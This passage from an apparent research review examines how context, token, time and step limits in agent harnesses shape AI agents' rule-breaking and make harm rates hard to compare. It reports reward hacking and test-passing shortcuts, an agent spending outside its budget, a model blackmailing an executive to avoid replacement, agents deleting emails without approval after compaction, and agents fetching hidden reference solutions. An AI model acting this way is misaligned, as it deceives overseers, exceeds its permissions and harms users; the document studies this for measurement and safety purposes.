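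Nakayashiki also varied how many records agents could check, making this one of the few experiments to test an enforced limit at several sizes. When agents could check only one record, they chose the decisive one in 5.3% of cases. The table gives the figures for larger limits. Its last column is derived from the reported effect of giving agents the decisive record.

| Records the agent could check | Agent checked the decisive record | Expected if it chose at random | Decisions that matched the current record |
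|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 43% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 85% |

Raising the allowance from two records to four more than quadrupled the share of decisions that matched the current record. With a small allowance, agents checked the note about the ban less often than chance, presumably because it seemed settled, though the experiment does not establish why. If a cap on tool calls has the same effect, agents would first drop the checks that seem least necessary, which could include some that a safety rule depends on.

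A single sentence of advice solved the problem without letting agents check more notes, so scarcity was not the only obstacle. In a version with three notes that stated bans, one of them out of date, agents could check two notes, and 16 of 150 decisions matched the current record. When Nakayashiki told agents to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options, all 150 decisions matched it. Advice of the same form to prefer the oldest notes had no effect.

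The experiment takes two turns, and its allowance limits records rather than steps, so it cannot show what happens as a run nears its end. The scenarios are also artificial, with six notes and an outdated ban placed exactly where it would do harm. Nakayashiki makes no claim about how often this happens in practice.

### Time budgets in machine-learning tasks

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating by agents working under a real time limit. Seven agents had to improve a small prediction program. They could score it against a public test set as often as they wanted and run a timer to see how much time remained. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on new data. In one task, the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Judges classified 57.1%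 of the runs as reward hacking.

The main experiment did not vary the time budget, so it cannot show whether the limit contributed to the violations. The agents also had instructions to keep experimenting until a human interrupted them. An agent that obeyed would work until the harness ended the run and could not finish early with an honest result.

A cheating rate can depend heavily on how much work an agent does. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. Among the rest, the rate was 46.8%. The researchers could not determine why Kimi's runs ended early. A tight cap can also end runs early, and in either case the agent looks more honest because it did less. In a separate analysis, runs with reward hacking tended to have accepted more intermediate improvements than clean runs by the same model on the same kind of task. This is consistent with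 a risk that accumulates over a run, but agents also differ in how they keep their logs.

Before building the benchmark, Prasad and colleagues tried to provoke cheating in autoresearch, an open-source program in which an agent repeatedly edits and tests a language model's training code. In some runs they told the agent that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration. In others they reduced the computing budget for each experiment and set targets that the agent could not reach. None of these runs produced clear cheating. This is weak evidence that scarcity has no effect, because there were few runs and they did not test the smaller budget separately from the impossible targets.

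A second pilot used PostTrainBench, in which an agent has a stated number of hours to train a small language model to do better on a test. No agent cheated in four runs with the original rules, which had budgets of 2, 6, 10 and 10 hours. The researchers then removed four rules that forbade specific cheats, such as training on the test questions, and ran five more attempts with budgets of 2 or 4 hours. Agents cheated in four of those five attempts.

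The agent cheated in four of the six runs of four hours or less and in none of the three longer runs, but all four cheats occurred in runs without the rules, so the short budgets may not be the cause. Two hours was the only budget tested both with and without the rules, and there the agent cheated in two of the three runs without them and not in the one run with them. Prasad and colleagues attribute the cheating to the missing rules, which they think led the agent to read its instructions as permission to do anything for a high score.

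## Reports of agents hurrying near context and token limits

Developers of coding agents have seen them hurry when they seemed to be running out of context, even though no one had scripted a deadline. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) gave this behaviour its name. Cognition's engineers had to rework the harness of its coding agent, Devin, when they moved it to the new Anthropic model in September 2025. The report describes what they observed during product development. It does not measure how a limit affects task success or how often agents break rules.

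### "Context anxiety" in Devin

According to Cognition, Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As a session approached the limit, the model began to summarise its progress and became more decisive about finishing its fixes. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

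An instruction at the start of the conversation did not stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition's engineers repeated it at the end of the prompt. They also switched on a trial version of the model's window that held one million tokens but let Devin use only 200,000, and Cognition reports that the model then behaved normally. After 180,000 tokens, a model with a 200,000-token window has 10% of it left, while a model with a million-token window has 82% left. If Devin had previously run with the standard 200,000-token window, the larger window left its usable space the same and changed only how much space the model believed it had.

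This suggests that an agent's belief about a limit can change its behaviour separately from the limit itself, as the anticipation effect requires. Devin had its own system for compacting old messages and could continue past a full window, so an agent that cut corners to finish before the window filled had no need to hurry.

Cognition's account, however, lacks nearly all the information needed to estimate an effect. It does not say how many sessions showed shortcuts before or after the change, and it describes no comparison on the same tasks. The engineers were revising prompts at the same time, and Anthropic may have served the million-token version differently in other respects. Cognition also does not say whether the shortcuts were crude but working fixes or workarounds such as edited tests, both of which save tokens. The increased decisiveness may sometimes have been what the user wanted.

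Other changes near the limit could affect safety indirectly. The model ran several tool calls at once early in a session but grew more cautious about this as the window filled. Cognition took this as a sign that training had taught the model to anticipate how much text its tools would return. If so, the model might also skip checks with long output, such as a full test run, though Cognition does not report this. The model also wrote more notes to itself near the limit, and these sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details.

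The million-token fix has a drawback: an agent that thinks it has 820,000 tokens left has no reason to save its notes or prepare an honest progress report before it reaches the real cap, which it doesn't know about. Cognition could accept this because its harness compacted the conversation. In a harness that simply stops at the cap, the agent would be cut off without warning instead of hurrying to finish.

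Agents can also get around a budget instead of hurrying to stay within it. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *RSIGym* that they stopped a run in which an agent had used resources outside its assigned spending budget, though this happened too early for a nearly exhausted budget to be a likely cause.

### Other models and newer harnesses

Other models besides Sonnet 4.5 have abandoned tasks they had room to finish. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. The longest solutions, with 12 disks, took 4,095 moves, and all the solutions fit within the models' output limits. The researchers used a panel of language models to identify failures in which the model gave up and cited a lack of capacity or tokens.

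These made up 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted Cognition's report, was thus far less prone to this kind of failure than the older Sonnet 3.7, at least on puzzles. But the detector counts only models that state their reason for giving up, so it would miss an agent that silently takes a shortcut.

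Igbinedion and colleagues also compared attempts in which the model mentioned a shortage of tokens with those in which it did not, allowing for the model and the number of disks. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the model mentioned a shortage, and its correct answers were 54% longer. Models overestimated the tokens an answer had taken by about 24% when they mentioned a shortage and underestimated them by 19% when they did not. The researchers think that overestimates lead models to give up, but they asked for the estimates after each attempt, so struggling with the puzzle might instead have caused the overestimates.

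The experiment shows that a false belief about tokens can accompany early stopping. It does not show whether the belief leads to forbidden shortcuts, because it measures task success and gives the models no opportunity to break a rule.

A year after Cognition's report, a newer Claude model still tended to finish when told that its context was running out. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested four models in an NVIDIA harness that lets a model decide when to compact its own history. The harness shows the model how much of its context it has used and warns it as it approaches the limit. In one test with a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to its first warning by acknowledging it and returning an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted the conversation and kept working.

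The comparison with Devin is loose because here the limit was real and the harness announced it. An agent that has the answer should return it, but Opus 5.5 may sometimes have stopped too soon. At small context limits, it scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness compacted it, and it used the compaction tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models. The study measured scores and token use, so its results would not show whether a rushed answer broke an instruction.

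Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" slightly differently, to mean compacting long before space runs short. They normally told models to consider compacting only after using 85% of the limit. When they removed that instruction, three of the four models compacted much sooner.

| Model | Context limit | Median use at first compaction, with the instruction | Median use at first compaction, without it |
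|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128K | about 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256K | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128K | almost never compacted | 16% |

One sentence in the harness's prompt changed how these models responded to the same context limit, so two laboratories could set identical limits and still get very different numbers of compactions. The researchers suggest that training may explain the early compaction, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs.

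Most harnesses instead compact the context automatically. Salle and colleagues report that harnesses usually do this when the window is 90% to 95% full, while *Slipstream* (2026) describes agent systems that compact well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their input grows. An agent in such a harness may never come near the end of its window, which should remove one reason to hurry, but the agent then depends on what the summaries keep.

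### The "desperate" direction in Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for a mechanism that could connect pressure with cheating. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they started with 171 emotion words, including "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

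For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion, starting from the 50th token, when the emotion should have been apparent. They subtracted the average across all the emotions to isolate what was particular to each one, and removed the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the space of activations. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and the researchers measure how active it is at any token by comparing the model's activations with it. They stress that such a vector does not show that the model feels anything.

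The link to token budgets comes from a single example. Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), shows part of a long coding session in which the "desperate" vector becomes active as the model notes that it is using up its token budget. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens, how strong the activation is compared with other stressful moments, or whether the model then behaved differently. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, not a lasting state, so the activation could have faded before the model next chose an action.

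The evidence on cheating comes from coding tasks whose requirements the model could not meet honestly. In one, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short running time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

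To test whether the vector influenced the choice, the researchers added it to the model's activations during a set of similar tasks, a technique called steering. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. This is stronger evidence than the correlation within one task because the researchers changed only the activations.

Inferring that a shrinking budget leads to cheating requires combining these two findings. In the coding session, a token budget activated the vector, but Anthropic reports no cheating. Steering changed the cheating rate in the impossible tasks, which involved no token budget. The short running time in those tasks was a requirement for the function the model was writing, so extra tokens or turns would not have made an honest solution possible. Steering may also push the activations further than a real budget would. No reported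 experiment varied the budget, measured the vector's activation and counted cheating on the same tasks.

In a separate test that more closely resembled a time limit, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant. It learned that it was going to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain", and steering towards that vector raised the blackmail rate. The scripted story combined the deadline with the threat of replacement, so it is impossible to tell how much the deadline mattered. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

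Steering also affected whether the cheating was visible in the model's writing. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased the "desperate" vector, cheating rose by as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A developer who reads transcripts for signs of hurry, as Cognition's engineers presumably did, could miss some shortcuts taken under pressure.

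*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to the Anthropic study, finds only partial support for the term "functional emotions". It argues that the vectors change what the model writes but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. This counts against reading the vector as a humanlike response to a deadline, but it doesn't undermine the steering result, which requires only that the vector affects behaviour.

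### Tests of whether compaction drops instructions

There is better evidence that a context limit leads to unsafe actions by making the agent lose its instructions than by making it hurry. The experiments on compaction count violations directly, and the harness's summary causes most of them, rather than a message about scarcity.

*Lost in Context Compaction* tested the inbox case described earlier, in which an agent could suggest emails to delete but had to wait for the user's approval. Before compaction, gpt-oss-120b deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. The harness then compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. After that, the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the user's approval requirement.

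The summaries kept the condition in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails without approval in 8% of the sessions that kept the condition and 37% of those that lost it. Comparing sessions before and after compaction overstates the effect of compaction, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction. When the researchers restated the condition alongside that message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

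Chen's experiment avoids this problem by sending the same forbidden request with and without compaction. A panel of three models judged whether the rule had survived compaction in 81 sessions. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 sessions where it survived, but did so in 40% of the 63 where it was lost. In both experiments, an agent that loses the rule may still not break it, because it may never attempt the forbidden action or may decline it for other reasons.

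How often a summary loses an instruction depends heavily on the test. The main tests in *Lost in Context Compaction* usually placed one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and the summaries kept 17% of these instructions on average. That average includes simple methods that kept none, such as retaining only the five most recent turns. Many of the instructions concerned style or preference rather than safety, so the figure is weak evidence about harm.

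Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 269 constraints that users had stated, the next summary kept 81%. Real constraints usually concern the current task, which may make them easier to retain. Summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has written, but a ban on touching a folder or editing tests may exist only in the conversation. The study did not measure whether agents went on to break the lost instructions.

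Much of this risk depends on the harness. In a separate comparison, Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels and then compacted the conversation. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool.

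Repeated compaction makes matters worse. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that agents such as Codex and Claude Code summarise a conversation that already contains their previous summary, so each round can only discard more. In Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. Early compaction may therefore be a safety risk, because a model that compacts at 16% of its limit, as Opus 5.5 did without the timing instruction, may compact more often and have more chances to lose a rule. Devoto and colleagues did not track rules through their runs, but their harness-driven version kept the initial instructions word for word, which should protect any rule stated there.

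Storing rules separately works well. Chen had the harness copy each rule into a protected part of the context and restore it after every compaction. None of the seven models then broke a rule, and the copy took about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so they were not simply refusing everything. A similar method in *Lost in Context Compaction* kept more than 90% of instructions.

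Chen's method protects only rules that the harness can find and quote. A user who asks an agent to fix failing tests rarely adds that the agent must not make them pass by rewriting them. The task clearly implies that rule, but the conversation may contain no sentence for the harness to copy.

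## How differing limits make harm rates incomparable between studies

Two studies of the same model can report different harm rates because their harnesses have different limits and because the researchers use different rules for counting runs that reach those limits. Most studies that vary limits or compare whole harnesses measure task success, but a few count something closer to harm.

### Limits in published studies

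*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of model and provider on synthetic office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), agents wrote programs that calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents built, arranged or animated 3D scenes to match images. All four studies measure task success. The last two rows of the table cover studies described earlier that count workarounds or forbidden actions.

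| Study | Limits on one run | What the agent is told | How a run that reaches a limit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Fewest calls that solve the task, plus two; two more turns than calls; 128,000 tokens; 1,024 tokens per reply | That it has a call budget, but not how large | Failure |
| Avanesyan and colleagues | 1 hour, 1 million tokens, 200 messages | All three limits | The grader scores whatever the agent has submitted |
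| Hamdi and colleagues | 2 hours, 2 million tokens, 200 iterations | The paper's summary of the prompt mentions no limits | Failure in the success rates; left out of the analysis of wrong submissions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 to 80 steps, depending on the task | The task specification doesn't say | The grader scores the final output |
| Sonthalia and colleagues | 10 hours, 5 million weighted tokens | Both limits, with tools to check them | Included when calculating the workaround rate |
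| Sehwag and colleagues | Up to 156 turns | Scripted deadlines that the harness does not enforce | No misuse, if the agent never used the forbidden tool |

The agents in these studies knew very different amounts about their limits. Avanesyan and colleagues restate the time, token and message limits in the agent's instructions and advise it to produce a valid submission before starting any long computation, so that reaching a limit cannot wipe out finished work. Xu and colleagues tell the agent to avoid "wasting the call budget on identical tool calls" but never give the size of that budget. An agent might economise from the first call, or it might ignore a budget it has no way to measure. Bouke's review found that readers of most safety evaluations cannot tell what the agent knew.

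The studies also differ in how they treat an agent that cannot finish within its limit. Avanesyan and colleagues ask their agent to submit the strongest working solution it can defend if the full method does not fit within the budget, which gives it a permitted way to finish. In PropensityBench, an agent that declared the task impossible received a more insistent message. If the two harnesses produced different harm rates for one model, this difference in treatment could matter as much as the size of any limit.

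### The same figure can be a different limit

Xu and colleagues set the call limit at two more than the minimum a task requires, so a task that takes at least two calls allows four, and one that takes at least 30 allows 32. Avanesyan and colleagues give every problem one hour, although the data for a problem range from 0.1 to 12 gigabytes. In the earlier worked example, a known cap raised the harm rate most on tasks that only just fit within it. The minimum-plus-two limit puts every task in roughly that position, while the one-hour limit does so only for problems that take nearly an hour. An agent that reacted to known limits in the same way in both studies could therefore have a higher harm rate in Xu and colleagues' study.

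Limits with the same number can also allow different amounts of work. The science benchmark and the engineering study both have a limit of 200, but the benchmark's limit applies to messages, including tool results, and the study's applies to agent iterations. An agent that makes one tool call per reply gets about 100 replies under the first limit and 200 under the second.

Token budgets are even harder to compare. Avanesyan and colleagues count the whole conversation again at every call. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its conversation per turn would reach their limit of 1 million in its 32nd turn, well before it ran out of messages. Sonthalia and colleagues give stored text less weight. If the same agent writes 500 of those 2,000 tokens and the provider has stored all the earlier text, it would reach a limit of 1 million tokens in its 89th turn. If a paper reports only "1 million tokens",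 this agent's run could therefore end in either turn, and the longer run gives it nearly three times as many opportunities to break a rule.

When a harness has several limits, the limit that researchers describe most prominently may not be the one that ends the runs. Xu and colleagues lengthened a task by placing the same facts behind a longer chain of records, each pointing to the next. Agents succeeded in 91.2% of runs when the task needed two calls, 87.5% when it needed six and 85.0% when it needed 14. When it needed 30, none of the 80 runs succeeded. The harness allowed 32 calls, but 69 of those runs exceeded the token budget, and none got past 23 calls. A reader who knew only the call limit would overestimate how many calls these agents could make.

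The same limit can affect models differently even within a single study. Xu and colleagues cap each reply at 1,024 tokens, and some providers count the model's reasoning toward that cap while others do not. Across nine configurations with reported reasoning token counts, 70.2% of the cut-off first replies to a large tool menu contained only reasoning, so the model had not yet chosen an action. Most of these replies came from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Avanesyan and colleagues found a similar disparity with a one-hour limit, under which the harness stopped 5.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's runs, 38.9% of MiMo V2.5's and 41.7% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Slow replies from a provider also count toward the hour.

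An agent can run out of time and still score well. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average score on the particle physics problems, although it ran out of time more often than the other two models. The harness scores whatever submission exists at the deadline, so an agent benefits from submitting early and then improving its work. The timed-out runs would have scored zero in a harness that treats every timeout as a failure.

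Step limits can also affect harm rates when they differ between tasks in one benchmark. SceneActBench allows 30 steps for two of its tasks and 35, 60 and 80 for the other three, and averages the five task scores equally. Suppose a safety benchmark used the same caps, every run reached its cap, and an agent had a constant 0.2% chance of a violation at each step. Its harm rate would be 5.8% on the tasks with the lowest cap and 14.8% on the task with the highest, with an average of 8.9%. If every task had a cap of 30, the average would be 5.8%. The higher caps would raise the reported rate by about half, even though the agent's chance of a violation at each step would be the same.

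### Counting runs that reach a limit

Suppose a researcher runs an agent 100 times. The harness stops 30 runs at the step cap before any violation, and the agent breaks a rule in 12 of the other 70. Counting the stopped runs as safe gives a harm rate of 12 out of 100, or 12%, which estimates how often the agent breaks a rule in a run under this cap. Dropping them gives 12 out of 70, or 17.1%, which overstates the risk of an average run because it excludes 30 runs in which the agent reached the cap without breaking a rule.

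Neither figure is the harm rate without a cap. That rate could be anywhere from 12%, if all 30 stopped runs would have finished without a violation, to 42%, if all 30 would have contained one.

How a researcher treats stopped runs can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a second agent never reaches the cap and breaks a rule in 15 of its 100 runs, a rate of 15% under either method. It looks worse than the first agent if stopped runs count as safe, and better if the researcher drops them.

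#### Runs that produced no answer

In the engineering study, for example, Hamdi and colleagues gave six models 17 tasks, with five attempts at each, in each of two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they wrote for the study, lets the model run Python code and submit an answer. OpenHands is a general coding harness with many more tools. Token or time limits ended nine of the 510 SimpleAgent runs and 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs. Two more OpenHands runs ended without a submission.

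The agent submitted code that failed the independent tests in 146 SimpleAgent runs and 103 OpenHands runs. The percentages in the table are calculated from these counts. Submitting wrong code is usually a mistake, not a violation, but it resembles harm in that an agent can't do it once the harness has cut off its run.

| Measure | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted wrong code, as a share of all runs | 28.6% | 20.2% |
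| Submitted wrong code, as a share of runs with a submission | 29.1% | 24.2% |
| Did not submit correct code, as a share of all runs | 30.4% | 36.9% |

OpenHands submitted wrong code less often, by 8.4 percentage points over all runs but only 4.9 over runs that submitted something. Some of its apparent advantage comes from runs that stopped before they could submit anything. If every run that reached a limit counts as a failure, OpenHands is the worse of the two. All three measures are defensible, but the first from one study can't be compared with the second from another because they are different quantities.

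This problem has already affected measurements of cheating. In BAITBENCH, Kimi K2.5's low cheating rate more than doubled when runs that recorded no experiments were excluded. The workaround rate in Sonthalia and colleagues' study is just as sensitive to which runs are counted, because they found only one workaround. Excluding the 21 runs that the harness stopped at the token limit would raise the rate from 1.7% to 2.6% if the run with the workaround finished on its own, or lower it to zero if that run was one of the 21.

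#### Runs that a safety filter blocked

Harnesses can also end a run because a safety filter refuses the request. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that already have limited access to a computer can keep it after the machine restarts or its owner revokes their login. Its success rate is a kind of harm rate, because success means the agent did something an attacker would want, although the agents were following instructions. The researchers ran five models in a common harness and reran three of them in commercial coding harnesses. With the commercial harnesses, they dropped any task on which the safety filter blocked all three attempts, which removed 22 of the 203 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and six for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code.

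| Model | Common harness, all 203 tasks | Commercial harness, blocked tasks dropped | Commercial harness, all 203 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% | 43.7% | 42.4% |

The last column counts blocked tasks as not completed. On the published figures, GPT-5.6 Sol seems slightly more dangerous in Codex than in the common harness, but it completed fewer tasks in Codex, 81 against 86. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap shrinks but keeps the same direction. Chen and colleagues disclose the smaller denominators. Dropping the blocked tasks makes sense for measuring what the model can do when nothing stops it. Someone who wants to know how often an attack succeeds in the deployed product should keep them, because a blocked attack is a safe outcome.

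#### Errors, repeated attempts and hidden violations

Studies also differ in how they count runs that crash. Xu and colleagues counted nine infrastructure failures against the models, while Avanesyan and colleagues dropped any run that such a failure interrupted. Nine failures among 26,576 hardly matter. Crashes could matter in a safety study if they were common and became more likely as a run went on, because the dropped runs would then tend to be the long ones, in which the agent had the most opportunities to break a rule.

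CyberPersistBench also counts a task as successful if any of three attempts succeeds. If an agent broke a rule in 12% of runs on every task, and its attempts were independent, 31.9% of tasks would have at least one violation in three attempts. If the violations instead came from the same 12% of tasks every time, the share would stay at 12%. A best-of-three rate can therefore be much higher than a per-run rate for the same agent, depending on how consistently the agent behaves across attempts at the same task.

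The order in which a grader checks a run can also hide violations. Xu and colleagues' grader checks nine requirements in a fixed order and records only the first one that a run fails. It checks whether the agent used the right tools, completed the workflow, answered correctly and cited the right records before it checks safety, meaning whether the agent changed anything it should not have. Of 20,408 graded runs, 3,725 failed, and only six received the safety label. But 3,709 of the failures had received an earlier label, so the grader's records do not show how many of them also contained a forbidden change. An audit also showed that a label may not describe what the agent did wrong. All 849 runs labelled as failures to select the right tool had made no tool call, and the harness had cut off 838 of them at the reply cap.

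### How far results move when one limit changes

Xu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of a single limit, because they changed the reply cap and kept the tasks, models and other budgets the same. They first found that showing agents 128 tools instead of eight lowered success by 12.3 percentage points across 21 configurations. They suspected that the reply cap was responsible, since a long menu seems to make some models reason for longer before their first action. They then ran the six configurations that reached the cap most often with caps of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The larger menu lowered success by 43.7 points under the small cap and by 2.7 points under the large one.

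In a separate test that quadrupled the cap to 4,096 tokens, the two models most prone to reaching the cap still did so in 20% to 25% of runs with the large menu. The menu's effect on their success changed little, from −23.6 to −21.3 points. A researcher who saw so little change might wrongly conclude that the limit was irrelevant.

These experiments measure success, but a reply cap can also lower measured harm rates. Most of the runs that the cap cut off ended before the agent had made any tool call, so the agent could not have deleted a file or sent an email. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the cap in 67.4% of its runs with the large menu. If a model broke a rule in 10% of the runs in which it acted, and the harness cut off 67.4% of its runs before it could act, its overall harm rate would be 3.3%. An equally risky model that reasoned briefly enough to stay under the cap would have a rate of 10%.

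The memory and processing power available to an agent can also limit it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, a larger difference than the gap between the leading models on some leaderboards.

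Under strict enforcement, the system shut down any task that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced these errors to 2.1%, but success did not rise measurably, because most of the affected agents had not been on course for a correct answer. With even more resources, success rose faster than errors fell, and agents could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as large software packages or heavy test suites.

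One task required fitting a statistical model. Some AI models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit. The memory limit therefore determined which habits worked. It could also affect habits that matter for safety. An agent that normally runs a full test suite before reporting might be unable to do so on a small machine, and then the infeasibility problem described earlier would apply. Anthropic did not count rule violations, so this remains a possibility.

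The effect of resource limits depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, where agents repair software, Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, and success rose by only 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the researchers have documented and matched their configurations. Its engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people use it, but they did not formally measure this variation.

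Avanesyan and colleagues raised the limits on one of their problems, in which an agent learns to distinguish particle jets, from 1 hour to 2.5 hours, from 1 million to 2 million tokens, and from 200 to 500 messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, averaged 0.84 with the ordinary limits and 0.94 with the larger ones, and its scores became much more consistent. The test does not isolate the effect of the larger budget because, as the researchers caution, they also changed how the harness accessed the model, and a fault that denied agents a graphics processor may have caused some of the timeouts.

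### Comparisons of whole harnesses

Changing the entire harness produces larger differences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in nine harnesses on 23 benchmarks. The average share of correct answers ranged from about 0.42 in the worst harness to 0.77 in the best. The ranking of harnesses also changed with the model and the task, and no single combination was best everywhere.

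Wang and colleagues describe this range as limited, because several measures of how the agents worked, such as planning, tool use and efficiency, varied even more. That matters for harm rates because violations happen during the work, so two harnesses that produce equally good answers may still give an agent very different numbers of opportunities to break a rule. But the harnesses differed in their prompts, tool formats and how they ran the agent's loop, so this comparison cannot show how much of the variation came from limits.

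Hamdi and colleagues' results show the effect of the token budget more clearly. Kimi K3 solved one engineering task in all five attempts when it wrote an answer in one go. In the OpenHands harness, which gave it tools to test and revise its code, it failed all five attempts because every run used up its fixed token budget before submitting. Limits do not explain every such loss. On another task, GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes when answering in one go to none in OpenHands, although it submitted an answer every time.

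A harness also determines which violations are possible. In preliminary runs, some of Hamdi and colleagues' agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their assigned workspace. The researchers then put OpenHands in a container that hid those files, but the agents kept their internet access, and some downloaded files from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. SimpleAgent had no internet access, so agents in it could not have done this. A higher rate of outside downloads in OpenHands than in SimpleAgent would therefore not show that long runs or tight budgets had encouraged them.

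Comparisons between a laboratory's own test harness and the product it sells need the same caution, because commercial harnesses often add safety filters, compact the conversation differently and use different limits. If an agent misbehaves less in the commercial harness, the result is useful to customers, but it does not show which change made the difference.

### Limits that rarely stop a run

Changing a limit has little effect if few runs reach it. Xu and colleagues included two models that seldom or never reached the small reply cap, and raising the cap sixteenfold changed the menu's effect on their success by only 2.8 and 1.0 points. In the particle-jet test, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on its own well before the limit when set to reason briefly, so it scored 0.806 with ordinary limits and 0.802 with larger ones. Some harness changes also made little difference. On the same 203 CyberPersistBench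 tasks, GLM-5.2 completed 31.5% in the common harness and 32.5% in Claude Code.

Different limits alone are not a reason to dismiss a comparison of harm rates. If the agents in two studies finish almost all their runs well before a limit they were not told about, the difference in limits is unlikely to explain much of the difference in harm rates. An announced limit needs more care because it might change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never reaches it. Repeated runs can also disagree for reasons unrelated to limits. When Xu and colleagues ran the same conditions more than once, the outcomes differed between 12.1% and 24.2% of the time, depending on the test.

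Some benchmark designers now choose limits that few runs reach. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task has an eight-hour timeout, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5, however, sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum reply length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team also treats any change to the agent's resources as a reason to rerun every model, so that scores from before and after the change do not appear side by side.

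This method would not necessarily make harm rates comparable. Terminal-Bench chose its limits by checking when changing them stopped affecting success, but violations can keep accumulating after success has levelled off. In the earlier worked example, the agent on the endless task had a 33.0% chance of a violation under a silent cap of 200 steps, and the chance would be 55.1% under a cap of 400. The agent fails the task under both caps, so a calibration based on success would treat them as equivalent.

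## Separating the effect of a limit from the behaviour of the model

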